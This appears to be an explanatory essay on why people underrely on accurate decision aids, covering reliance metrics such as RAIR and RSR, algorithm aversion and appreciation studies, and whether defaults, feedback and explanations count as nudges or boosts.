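# Nudging or boosting people who rely too little on accurate decision aids

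## What is underreliance on a decision aid, and why does it happen?

A decision aid is a formula, algorithm or AI system that advises a person but leaves the decision to them. Examples include a credit score on a loan officer's screen and software that marks suspicious patches on X-rays for a radiologist. Such aids are often more accurate than the people who use them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes two reviews that found this advantage. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that formulas beat human judges. A meta-analysis of 136 studies in 2000 found that algorithms outperformed people by about 10% on average.

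People often ignore accurate decision aids. Employers and designers can respond with a nudge, which changes how the choice is presented (the software might fill in the aid's answer in advance), or a boost, which improves people's ability to judge the aid (through training or practice with feedback, for example). Which one suits a workplace depends on why people there ignore the aid and how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

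Reliance means following the aid's advice, whatever the person feels about the aid. Underreliance is rejecting the advice when following it would have been better. Overreliance is following the advice when the aid is wrong and the person would have been right. Selective reliance is following the aid where it is right and overruling it where it is wrong. These terms all depend on hindsight, so a person can overrule the aid for a good reason, such as a fact that the aid lacks, and still be counted as underrelying if they turn out wrong. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone uses an aid badly, and a rate over many cases is much better evidence.

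Trust is an attitude toward the aid. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape what people do. For example, a clerk with forty cases to clear may follow a program she distrusts, while a colleague who trusts it may overrule it because he knows the customer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated moderately (r = 0.425) with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. An intervention that makes people like an aid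 more may therefore do little to change their decisions.

### Measuring reliance

To measure reliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have answered alone. The usual method takes two steps: the person gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. If the first answer already matches the advice, the final answer gives no clue to whether the person relies on the aid. The informative cases are the disagreements in which one side is right, and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, gave these two separate rates:

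- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the aid right, the share in which the person switches to the aid.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the aid wrong, the share in which the person stays with their own answer.

A perfect user would score 1 on both, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. A low RAIR is underreliance and a low RSR is overreliance. With two possible answers, and a person who never drops an answer that the aid shares, the accuracy of the final decisions is

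Accuracy = P(both right) + P(person wrong, aid right) × RAIR + P(person right, aid wrong) × RSR

Suppose a dispatcher has to predict whether each delivery will arrive on time. Alone, she is right 70% of the time, and an aid for the same task is right 85% of the time. Their errors are independent. When they disagree, she follows the aid 40% of the time, but she can't tell when it is right, so her RAIR is 0.4 and her RSR is 0.6. The table compares her with a second dispatcher who is equally accurate alone and resists the aid just as often when it is wrong (RSR 0.6), but switches to it far more often when it is right (RAIR 0.9).

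| First answer | Aid | Deliveries per 1,000 | Right in the end: RAIR 0.4, RSR 0.6 | Right in the end: RAIR 0.9, RSR 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 595 | 595 | 595 |
| wrong | right | 255 | 102 | about 230 |
| right | wrong | 105 | 63 | 63 |
| wrong | wrong | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| all | | 1,000 | 760 | about 888 |

The first dispatcher's final accuracy is 76%, six points better than she would do alone and nine points worse than the aid. Of her 240 wrong answers per thousand, underreliance accounts for 153 and overreliance for 42. In the other 45, she and the aid were both wrong. The second dispatcher's final accuracy is about 89%, which is higher than the aid's.

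Part of the difference between the two dispatchers comes from following the aid more often, and part from following it in the right places. A dispatcher who blindly follows the aid in a share f of disagreements has an accuracy of 0.70 + 0.15f, which can never exceed the aid's own 85%. The second dispatcher follows the aid in about 75% of disagreements, which would give about 81% accuracy if she did so blindly. So following the aid more often adds five points here, and telling good advice from bad adds another seven or eight. For a blind follower, RAIR and RSR add up to 1 whatever share she follows, so a sum above 1 is a sign of selective reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction in general terms, between the loss from following an aid too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

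To beat the aid, the person has to make more good overrides than bad ones. In the example, 105 × RSR must exceed 255 × (1 − RAIR), so if RSR is 0.6, RAIR must exceed about 0.75. This is hard to achieve because an aid that is much better than its user makes few errors to catch and leaves many chances to overrule it wrongly.

How often a person follows an aid is a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an aid that is right on 7 of 10 recommendations and a person who accepts 7 of the 10. If the three rejected recommendations are the three wrong ones, the person scores 100%. If all three are right, the person scores 40%. An intervention can also raise accuracy just by making people follow the aid more often, without improving their judgment.

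Recent data show that happening. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) an AI system was right on 75% of trials, and participants overrode it on 30.5% of trials: 20.8 points of that went against correct advice and 9.7 points against wrong advice. If each override of wrong advice produced a right answer, they finished at about 64%, well below the AI alone. The experiment compared four interfaces. With one of them people accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice; with another they accepted 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The first number went up by roughly as much as the second went down. On the same assumption accuracy rose from about 62% to about 67%, and people had become no better at spotting errors. (These shares cover all trials, including those where the person would have agreed with the AI anyway, so they are not the same thing as RAIR and RSR.)

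RAIR and RSR also have a weakness, because they require people to give an answer before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real jobs the advice is on the screen from the start, and that people who have just committed to an answer may anchor on it. That would make underreliance look worse in the laboratory than it is at work. The design is still standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and about half gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise.

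### Aversion and appreciation

The best-known account of underreliance is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well, which often appears after people see the algorithm err. Dietvorst and colleagues named it and ran five studies on it, with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as MBA admissions officers. They read the application data of real former students and forecast each student's performance as a percentile of the class. A statistical model built on the same data also forecast each student's percentile. The experimenters first randomly assigned people either to no practice or to 15 practice forecasts with feedback on their own performance, the model's, or both. Each person then chose, once, whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten rounds, at $1 for each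 forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate in every study, with human forecasters making 15–29% more error on the MBA task and 90–97% more on a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. In the first study, betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. Yet in all four studies that varied whether people saw the model perform, those who had seen it were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters perform, 610 saw the model win. The effect remains when only those who saw the model win are compared with people who had not watched it, though in the smaller of the two airline studies it is then not statistically significant. Seeing the model make errors lowered people's confidence in it every time, but seeing a human make bigger errors lowered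 confidence in the human in only one study.

This shift in choice is easy to overstate. In the largest study (1,036 people), among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to forecast perfectly, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had, which is still a majority. Participants also had to use the model for every forecast or for none, so those who picked it accepted all its forecasts (RAIR 1, RSR 0). The studies therefore measure willingness to hand over a task, not how people would treat the advice case by case.

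Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave the same advice more weight if they believed that an algorithm, rather than other people, had produced it, which seems to be the opposite of algorithm aversion. They measured weight on advice as the distance a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of 20 pounds, a weight of 0.45. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. The experimenters found the same pattern in forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). They also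 asked 119 researchers to predict the romantic attraction result, and the researchers predicted algorithm aversion.

Experts behaved differently. The team asked 301 lay people and 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs, to make one judgment about a photograph and three business and political forecasts. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay people. The groups differed in much besides expertise (for example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men), and 70 people answering four questions is a small sample. Still, the finding matters for workplaces, where the people who use decision aids are usually experienced.

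The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues tested people before they had any evidence of how the algorithm performed, and in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people without such evidence also preferred the model or were indifferent. People became averse to the model after seeing it make errors. People can also prefer algorithms to other advisers and still underrely on them. In a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants received advice that averaged the estimates of 314 others and deserved nearly full weight. Participants gave it a weight of only about 0.34, compared with 0.24 for advice from one random person.

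Both teams studied simple statistical aids, before chatbots, and later work makes a general dislike of algorithms look even weaker. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, ran a preregistered experiment in which people judged whether answers to economic questions were correct, after reading that either human economists or AI chatbots had written them. They did not favour the answers attributed to humans. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, had people choose between an algorithm and a human expert to invest money for them, and found no reliable preference. For picking a romantic date, people leaned slightly toward the human, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint was 4. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) followed teams that answered questions with AI help and found both underreliance and overreliance to be rare. The teams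 missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

Underreliance still occurs, although people also defer to chatbot advice that is mostly wrong, as *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public rejected correct algorithmic advice 45.1% of the time, and participants from the US Military Academy at West Point rejected it 44.4% of the time. The paper counts these rejections as algorithm aversion but acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. That distinction matters for reducing underreliance, since the same rejection can have different causes.

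### Four causes

When the dispatcher and the aid disagree, the aid is right in 255 of 360 cases, or 71%, so she should nearly always accept its answer unless she knows something special about the delivery. She might not do so because she thinks the aid is right only 65% of the time, in which case she would expect it to be right in just 44% of their disagreements. Or she might know the aid's accuracy but believe that she herself is right 90% of the time, in which case she would expect the aid to be right in 39% of disagreements. Either way, she keeps her own answer, so an observer sees the same behaviour. Telling her that the aid is 85% accurate would correct her error about the aid but not her error about herself.

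The evidence from Dietvorst and colleagues points first to a wrong belief about the aid as a cause of underreliance. Seeing the model err lowered participants' confidence in it, and this drop statistically mediated the effect of seeing the errors, while confidence in the human did not. Part of the problem is that people expect too much at the start. In the largest study, participants with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it managed 6. People who expect an aid to be near perfect will be disappointed as soon as they watch it, even if it outperforms them. Participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which gives people some reason to forgive a human error but hold the same error against a formula. Correcting these beliefs calls for information about how the aid performs compared with the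 person, over enough cases that one bad miss does not dominate.

**Some people rely too little on an aid because they overrate their own judgment.** In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, instead of the usual five. These participants became more confident in their own forecasts and fewer of them chose the model, though their confidence in the model did not change. Logg and colleagues found a similar pattern in the airline task. When people chose between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own estimate. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale), but people rated themselves above a fellow participant. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also found that people who overrate their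 own skill tend to rely too little on AI advice. Outside support for a wrong answer makes people hold on to it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams with a wrong answer that one AI system had confirmed went on to reject correct help 64.5% of the time. These people lack an accurate picture of their own record, and praising the aid will not give them one.

**Some people may dislike losing control.** They may judge both themselves and the aid correctly and still want to decide. Schaap and colleagues varied how good the expected result was and whether the participant kept the final say, for both an algorithm and a human expert. In an imagined investment, the expected return explained 20–26% of the variation in people's preferences and control only 1–2%. When participants had a real £1 to invest, control had no detectable effect. In dating, control explained 13–15% and the accuracy of the match 8–10%.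 So the wish for control seems to depend heavily on how personal the decision is. In the study's "no control" options, the algorithm or the expert acted without the participant's approval, whereas a decision aid leaves the decision to the user. This cause should therefore matter most where an aid is officially advisory but a manager questions every override. Remedies return some influence to the user, for example by giving people a say in how the algorithm works, which *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists among the strategies researchers have tried.

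A desire for control cannot fully explain why people avoid a model after seeing it err. In the last study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so neither option gave them control, but seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it.

Antoniou's model can separate false beliefs about an aid from distaste for it. A person accepts an answer if its expected quality is at least c, the discomfort of taking an answer from that kind of source. The expected quality is a weighted average, (a × m + b × s) / (a + b), where m is the quality the person expects in advance from such sources, s is the quality they can see in this particular answer, and a and b are the precision of each. As b grows, the person can better judge the answer itself, so m matters less, but c does not change. So if people reject an aid's advice when they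 cannot check it and accept it when they can, the cause was a false belief. If they still reject it when they can check it, the cause is something closer to distaste, which would include a dislike of losing control. Antoniou's own experiment found no aversion, so the test has yet to be used on a case where there is aversion to explain, though it would be inexpensive for an employer to run.

**The effort of using the aid.** People weigh the benefit of thinking hard against the effort it takes, as Raees and Papangelis note in their review. Most of the research they cite ties effort to overreliance, because accepting advice on the screen is easier than checking it. Effort leads to underreliance when consulting the aid is itself work, as it is for the dispatcher, who has to open a second program, type in the route and wait. There is less evidence for this cause than for the others, since participants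 in the experiments above could get the advice, or choose to use it, with almost no effort. But the example shows why effort could matter a good deal. The dispatcher has to look up every delivery, and the aid disagrees with her on only 36 in 100. If she always followed it, 100 lookups would bring her 15 more right answers. Since she follows it in 40% of disagreements, they bring her 6. A person who already doubts the aid thus gets less out of consulting it, and has less reason to bother the next time. If the advice appeared on her screen automatically, she could start using it with almost no effort and without changing her mind about the aid or herself.

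## What makes an intervention a nudge or a boost?

An employer who fills in the aid's answer on the dispatcher's screen but leaves her free to change it is nudging her. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term in *Nudge* (2008). Their definition, reproduced in Herzog and Hertwig's *Boosting* (2025), is any feature of the choice architecture, meaning how options are arranged and presented, that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding options or changing people's economic incentives much. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid", so putting fruit at eye level is a nudge but banning junk food is not. Docking the dispatcher's pay for every override would not be a nudge, and neither would demanding a written report each time.

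In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) defines nudges broadly, counting reminders, warnings and GPS devices because they steer people but let them go their own way. By that standard a decision aid is itself a nudge, because it recommends an answer and leaves the decision to the user. If staff ignore the aid, their employer can add a stronger nudge or try another kind of intervention.

The main alternative to a nudge is a boost. In *Nudging and Boosting*, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define boosts as interventions that target people's competences rather than their immediate behaviour. A competence can belong to one domain, such as keeping accounts, or apply across many, such as understanding statistics. A boost can build a competence by changing the person (teaching a new routine or rule of thumb), the environment (presenting information more clearly), or both. Because boosts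 are supposed to preserve people's agency, people must be able to see what a boost is for and to turn it down. An hour of training that taught the dispatcher to compare her own record with the aid's would qualify if she could skip it or ignore it afterwards.

Someone who nudges people by preselecting the aid's answer has already decided that they should follow it more. Boosting people by teaching them to judge the aid leaves that decision to them, and a dispatcher who learns that the aid does badly on mountain routes may overrule it more often than before. A boost is therefore a less certain way to increase reliance, but it can improve decisions even when reliance falls.

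### Seven differences

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff separate nudges from boosts on seven dimensions: target, roots in research, causal path, view of the mind, reversibility, ambition, and ethical implications. They compare the clearest cases of each, namely nudges that teach nothing (such as defaults) and boosts meant to last.

Pension plans show how nudges and boosts differ in what they target. In *Nudge Versus Boost*, Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) describe two plans that enrolled employees automatically unless they chose otherwise. When the default contribution was 3%, 28% of employees ended up at that rate. When it was 6%, 49% ended up at 6%. Employees did not have to learn anything about pensions. In their 2017 paper, they sketch a boost with the same goal. Employees would learn simple rules, such as splitting savings equally among the available options, and would practise imagining their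 future selves, because people who feel connected to their future selves are more willing to wait for a reward. Some would then save more and others might not. A researcher can evaluate the default by looking at contributions alone, but evaluating the boost also requires finding out what employees have learned to do.

A nudge works through mental habits that people already have. Save More Tomorrow, a savings programme that Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, asks employees to commit today to raising their contributions with each future pay rise. It relies on two such habits without changing either. People strongly prefer money now to money later, but the preference weakens when both dates lie in the future, so a cut in next year's spending feels acceptable. Once people join, inertia keeps them in. Among employees who said they could not afford a pay cut now, 79% signed up.

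A boost must change a person's skills, knowledge or tools before it changes their behaviour. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff give the example of a training course for owners of very small businesses. It taught them to keep business and household money in separate drawers, to move money between the drawers only with a written IOU, and to count the business drawer at the end of the month, without teaching them to calculate profits. The course improved the owners' financial practices, reporting and revenues, and had a larger effect than a standard accounting course.

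It is not always obvious which path an intervention takes. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig point out that researchers attribute the effect of defaults either to inertia or to people reading a default as a recommendation. If the dispatcher leaves the preselected answer alone because changing it is a bother, she has learned nothing, and the effect should end when her employer turns preselection off. If she takes the preselection as a sign that her firm has checked the aid and found it good, she has a new belief about the aid and may still act on it after preselection is turned off.

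The view of the mind is the most disputed of the seven dimensions. Nudging grew out of the heuristics-and-biases programme, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and their followers catalogued systematic errors in judgment. In Kahneman's account, the mind has a fast, automatic System 1, which is prone to bias, and a slow, deliberate System 2, which could correct the errors but often doesn't. Experts in business, medicine and politics make these errors too, which suggests that long experience does not eliminate them. If that is right, changing how options are presented looks cheaper and more reliable than teaching people to choose better.

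Advocates of boosts hold different theories of the mind, but they have to agree that people's skills can improve. Herzog and Hertwig argue that the bleak view of people's abilities is partly due to how researchers ran their experiments. Studies in the 1950s and 1960s usually gave people repeated trials with feedback, and a review of them found that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Later research on biases mostly used written scenarios, with no practice and little feedback.

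Their favourite evidence concerns the format of statistics. If the dispatcher is told that she is right 70% of the time and the aid 85%, she will struggle to work out how often the aid is right when they disagree. She can see the answer at once if she is told that they disagree on 360 of every 1,000 deliveries and that the aid is right on 255 of those. Psychologists call counts like these, which come from tallying cases as they occur, natural frequencies. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff report that switching from probabilities to natural frequencies improved the statistical inferences of students, patients, doctors and lawyers without any instruction. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) used a computer tutorial to teach people to make the conversion themselves, and their performance had not dropped 15 weeks later. This is good evidence that people can learn one statistical skill, but it does not show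 whether training can also cure overconfidence or a dislike of losing control, which are among the causes of underreliance.

Sunstein rejects the idea that nudges depend on a low opinion of people. He argues that a GPS helps even drivers who have no bias, and that a default can simply make life easier. He also objects to defining nudges as interventions that exploit biases, as Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig do when they isolate what was new about nudging. The dispatcher's case supports his objection, since putting the advice on her main screen would save effort for a perfectly rational dispatcher too. The two sides still disagree about how often teaching is worth the trouble.

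Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe nudges as local repairs and boosts as giving people competences they can use elsewhere. Preselection on the delivery screen won't help the dispatcher if she moves to a firm with a different aid, but she could still use her skill at comparing track records. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also see an ethical difference, arguing that a boost needs people's cooperation and so cannot work without their knowledge, whereas some nudges may. Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge versus Boost*, deny that the distinction makes a normative difference.

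### The reversibility criterion

The seventh dimension, reversibility, is also a practical test. If a policymaker removes a successful intervention, changes nothing else, and behaviour returns to its earlier state, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say the intervention was probably a nudge. If the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost. They reason that a nudge changes the situation but not people's abilities, so its effect ends when the situation changes back. A boost builds a competence, which people keep and will go on using if the behaviour fits their values.

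They add, however, that a nudge that acts repeatedly, such as a rearranged cafeteria where people eat every day, can create a routine that outlasts the nudge. They say such a nudge has had a boosting side effect and has turned into a boost.

For decision aids, this concession goes too far. Suppose that when the dispatcher and the aid disagree, preselection raises how often she follows the aid from 40% to 75%, regardless of whether the aid is right. After a year, the employer switches preselection off. If she drops back to 40%, it was a nudge. If she stays at 75%, the criterion suggests it was a boost, but she could have stayed there for either of two reasons. She may have fallen into a habit of accepting the aid's answer without getting better at recognizing when it is wrong, which would leave her about 81% accurate. Or she may have learned where the aid tends to fail, which would make her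 about 89% accurate while following it just as often.

A boost must build a competence, and a dispatcher gains competence in judging the aid only if she learns where it fails. The test for a decision aid should therefore measure RAIR and RSR after the intervention ends, not just how often people follow the advice. During the intervention, an employer could preselect the aid's answer only on routes where it rarely errs. RAIR and RSR would then add up to more than 1, the sign of selective reliance, but only because the employer, not the dispatcher, was telling good advice from bad.

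The criterion can also lead researchers to mistake a boost for a nudge. Skills fade without practice, so the effect of a successful boost may have disappeared if researchers test for it late enough. Some boosts are also not meant to have lasting effects.

### Educative nudges and short-term boosts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call a boost short-term if it improves performance only in a specific context. When a health authority explains a medical test in natural frequencies, readers understand that test better, but they may not understand the next leaflet any better if it uses percentages. Herzog and Hertwig also class fact boxes as short-term boosts. One such box shows, in absolute numbers, what happened to men who were screened for prostate cancer and men who were not.

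Sunstein calls warnings, reminders and nutrition labels educative nudges because they inform people's choices, whereas a default works even on people who are not paying attention. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that educative nudges and short-term boosts largely overlap. Both are local fixes that require a little motivation and skill from the user. The reversibility criterion can't distinguish them, since the effect of either may disappear when the label or leaflet is removed.

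Sunstein went further in 2016, writing that "some of the best nudges are boosts". If he is right, a boost is a kind of nudge. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff respond that a government can require clear labels, but it cannot control how every drug company, doctor and patient group presents its statistics. Boosting aims to prepare people for situations without helpful labels, including those where a company nudges them for its own benefit. They add that Thaler and Sunstein show little interest in this aim in their book, and that its index has no entry for "competence", "knowledge" or "skills".

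The argument about reach is a good reason to distinguish long-term boosts from nudges, but not to distinguish short-term boosts from educative nudges. The point about the index is weaker, because it concerns what two writers cared about in 2008 and not how any intervention works. In practice the two sides are close. Sunstein describes teaching statistical literacy as more ambitious than educative nudges, and usually a complement to them, which puts the main boundary roughly where his critics put it. For an employer, the name of the middle category matters less than whether staff still need the intervention to judge the aid well.

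The same intervention can also be a boost for one person and a nudge for another. *The ethics of boost* (Bovens, 2025) discusses an intervention that advocates of boosting recommend, in which parents lengthen family meals so that children eat more fruit and vegetables. It argues that the parent who plans the meals gains a competence but the children do not, and that for them the longer meal is a nudge. Likewise, a course that teaches supervisors to design good defaults boosts the supervisors, while the defaults nudge the dispatchers.

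People can also nudge themselves, and Herzog and Hertwig count teaching them to do so as a boost. They cite an app that makes users wait a few seconds before opening a site or app they have chosen to use less. After six weeks, users opened the apps they had picked 57% less. A dispatcher who knows that she misjudges long rural routes could set her own screen to preselect the aid's answer for those routes. If her employer chose that setting for her, it would be a nudge. If the employer first asked whether she wanted the answer filled in, that would come close to what Herzog and Hertwig describe as "nudge plus", a nudge that includes a moment of reflection.

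### Classifying interventions on decision aids

The table applies these criteria to common responses to underreliance. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff class defaults and social norms as nudges, and training in natural frequencies as a long-term boost. The two rows on explanations follow Franklin's (2022) proposal in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

| Intervention | What it changes | What may remain after it ends | Class |
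|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected advice | What happens if the user does nothing | Perhaps a habit of accepting | Nudge |
| "Algorithms are standard here" | What the user thinks colleagues do | Perhaps a memory of the message | Nudge |
| Outcome feedback | The user's experience of when the aid and the user err | Whatever the user has learned | Boost, long-term if the learning lasts |
| Permanent accuracy display | The information on screen at the moment of decision | Some remembered figures, which go out of date | Short-term boost at most |
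| Natural-frequency training | The user's skill at turning percentages into counts | The skill | Long-term boost |
| Explanation of a single recommendation | What the user knows about this case | Little, unless the user sees patterns over many cases | Close to an educative nudge |
| Explanation of how the aid works overall | What the user knows about the aid | Knowledge of the aid | Close to a boost |

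A pure frame describes the same facts in different words, such as saying that an aid is "right on 85 deliveries in 100" or "wrong on 15 in 100". The message that algorithms are standard is not a frame in this strict sense, because it adds a fact about what colleagues do. If those colleagues had good reasons for using the aid, that fact is weak evidence that the aid works. The message is still a nudge, because it does not make dispatchers better at spotting bad advice.

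Outcome feedback, which tells people the right answer after each decision, is harder to classify. It gives them the information to learn when the aid fails and how good they are themselves, but they have to do the learning, so it is a boost by design. It does not necessarily work as one, since participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues turned away from a better model after seeing its results. The reversibility criterion does not settle such cases, because it applies only to interventions that have already worked.

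A permanent accuracy display is easy to misclassify as a long-term boost, because the display is permanent but what the user learns from it may not be. Suppose the dispatcher's screen always shows that the aid was right in 255 of its last 360 disagreements with her, and she starts following it more. The display closely resembles the health authority's leaflet, since someone else supplies the figures and they apply to one tool in one place. If the employer switches it off, she may remember the number for a while and act on it, but she cannot update it or produce a similar figure for another aid. Her behaviour may then drift back to where it started, so the display is a short-term boost at most. It would become a long-term one only if she also learned to keep such a tally herself.

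Displaying a decision aid's accuracy can fall short of a short-term boost. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff warn that information alone is often not enough, because statistics can be opaque, misleading or overwhelming. An "85% accurate" badge gives a dispatcher no information about her own record or about the cases where she and the aid disagree. If she follows the aid more because the badge is large and green, the badge is working as a nudge.

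Franklin places some types of explanation of an AI system's output near nudges and others near boosts. A local explanation covers a single output. For example, it might show that rain and distance contributed most to the prediction that a delivery would be late. A concept-based explanation does this in terms of ideas people already understand, such as "rush hour". Franklin places both near disclosure nudges, because they give users a small amount of relevant information when they are deciding whether to accept the advice. A global explanation shows how much each input matters to the aid in general. A counterfactual explanation shows how the output would have changed with different inputs, for example that the aid would have predicted an on-time arrival if the van had left an hour earlier. Franklin places these two near boosts. Global explanations could teach people which factors matter in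 their field, and counterfactual ones could teach them when the aid is likely to err.

The proposal is theoretical, and its weakest part is the classification of counterfactual explanations as boosts. Like local explanations, they usually concern one case and appear at the moment of decision, so the argument for calling them boosts depends on what people might learn from seeing many of them. But a dispatcher who sees a thousand local explanations might also notice that rain is always the reason given. Franklin leaves open whether either kind of explanation teaches people anything, and notes that 32% of the 241 papers in a review of explanation methods included no evaluation.

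To find out, Franklin proposes an experiment with doctors who look for pneumonia in X-ray images. One group would work alone, another with an AI tool, a third with the tool and local explanations, and a fourth with the tool and global explanations. Two weeks later, all the doctors would do the same task without the tool or explanations. If they performed as well as they had with help, Franklin would take that as a sign that the tool or its explanations had built their capability.

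This experiment applies the reversibility criterion, but the researchers would have to compare each group's later results with those of the doctors who had worked alone throughout, because a doctor whom the tool never helped would also perform the same two weeks later. The experiment also measures how well doctors read X-rays without the tool, which is a different competence from judging the tool's advice. A doctor could learn which images the tool misreads and still be no better at reading them alone. To detect that kind of learning, the researchers would have to bring the tool back without the explanations and check whether doctors who had seen explanations had higher RAIR and RSR than doctors who never had.

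## How far do defaults and framing raise the use of an accurate aid?

Defaults can change what a large share of people do. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites retirement saving as an example of successful nudging: when US employers began to enrol new hires in plans automatically, participation rose from 49% to 86%. There is less evidence on how much defaults raise the use of decision aids, and much of it comes from surveys about imagined situations.

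A default for a decision aid can be weak or strong. In the weak form, which is already common, the advice appears without the user asking for it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* notes that search engines increasingly show AI summaries by default, and that workplace software may display a recommendation before users have formed their own judgment. In the strong form, called preselection, the software also fills in the aid's answer.

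Users may keep a filled-in answer out of inertia, or because they read it as their firm's recommendation. A default also sets a reference point. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, draw on earlier work suggesting that people treat a default as something they have already chosen, and judge any alternative by what they would give up. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which puts the alternative at a disadvantage. They also forgive errors of inaction more readily than errors of action, so the dispatcher may blame herself less for leaving the aid's wrong answer in place than for typing a wrong answer over the aid's right one.

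None of these mechanisms teaches an overconfident user how often she is wrong, though inertia may lead her to accept the aid's answer anyway.

### The size of the default effect

*Worse Than Human?*, by Bambauer and Risch, tested how US adults respond to a default when choosing between a human and an algorithm. It collected more than 4,300 responses, of which 3,971 were usable. Each respondent read one of four imagined situations: a coffee shop picking a customer for a gift card, a traffic court ruling on a disputed fine, a bank considering a loan, or a clinical trial selecting patients for a promising treatment. The software randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision, then described the error rate, cost and speed of each and let the respondent stay or switch.

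Of those who started with the algorithm, 62% kept it, while about 42% of those who started with the human switched to the algorithm, a difference of about 20 percentage points. In the regression, with the other variables held constant, starting with the algorithm multiplied the odds of choosing it (the share who choose it divided by the share who don't) by 2.77.

The default's effect of about 20 points hardly changed when the algorithm offered a better price or was faster. At equal price and speed, 48% of those who started with the algorithm chose it, against 28% of those who started with the human. When the algorithm offered a better price, the figures were 71% and 51%, and when it was faster, 67% and 46%. But when respondents read that the human's error rate was high and the algorithm's low, 72% of those who had started with the human switched, so the default could make much less difference.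 If the same holds at work, preselecting the aid will raise its use most where staff do not already know that it is better than they are.

The effect is probably smaller in practice, for several reasons. The survey had no group without a default, so the 20 points measure the difference between two opposite defaults, and the gain over a neutral screen would presumably be smaller. As an attention check, respondents also had to name their assigned decision-maker just before choosing, which may have made the assignment more salient than a filled-in box would. The algorithm in these stories decides the respondent's case instead of giving advice, so the survey measured a stated preference about who should judge you rather than reliance on advice. Finally, respondents earned 50 cents whatever they chose, and real stakes can matter. In the experiments on saying "I don't know", money made participants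 more likely to override the AI's advice.

### What experience does to a default

*The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) reports two experiments, with 180 and 165 participants. In each, people chose between two options 100 times and saw the results, and more points meant a better chance of a $1.50 bonus. The screen marked one option as the recommended default. In the first experiment people had to click on the option they wanted, and in the second the software had already selected the default. The options swapped sides at random, so people could tell them apart only by the mark.

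At the start, a little over 70% took the marked option when they had to click on it, and 90% took it when it was preselected. Someone who ignored the mark would have picked that option half the time, so the recommendation alone raised uptake by about 20 points. Preselection appears to have added nearly as much again, though the two groups were separate samples. Saving time probably explains little of this further increase, because the experimenters disabled the "Next" button for the first two seconds of each trial in the second experiment.

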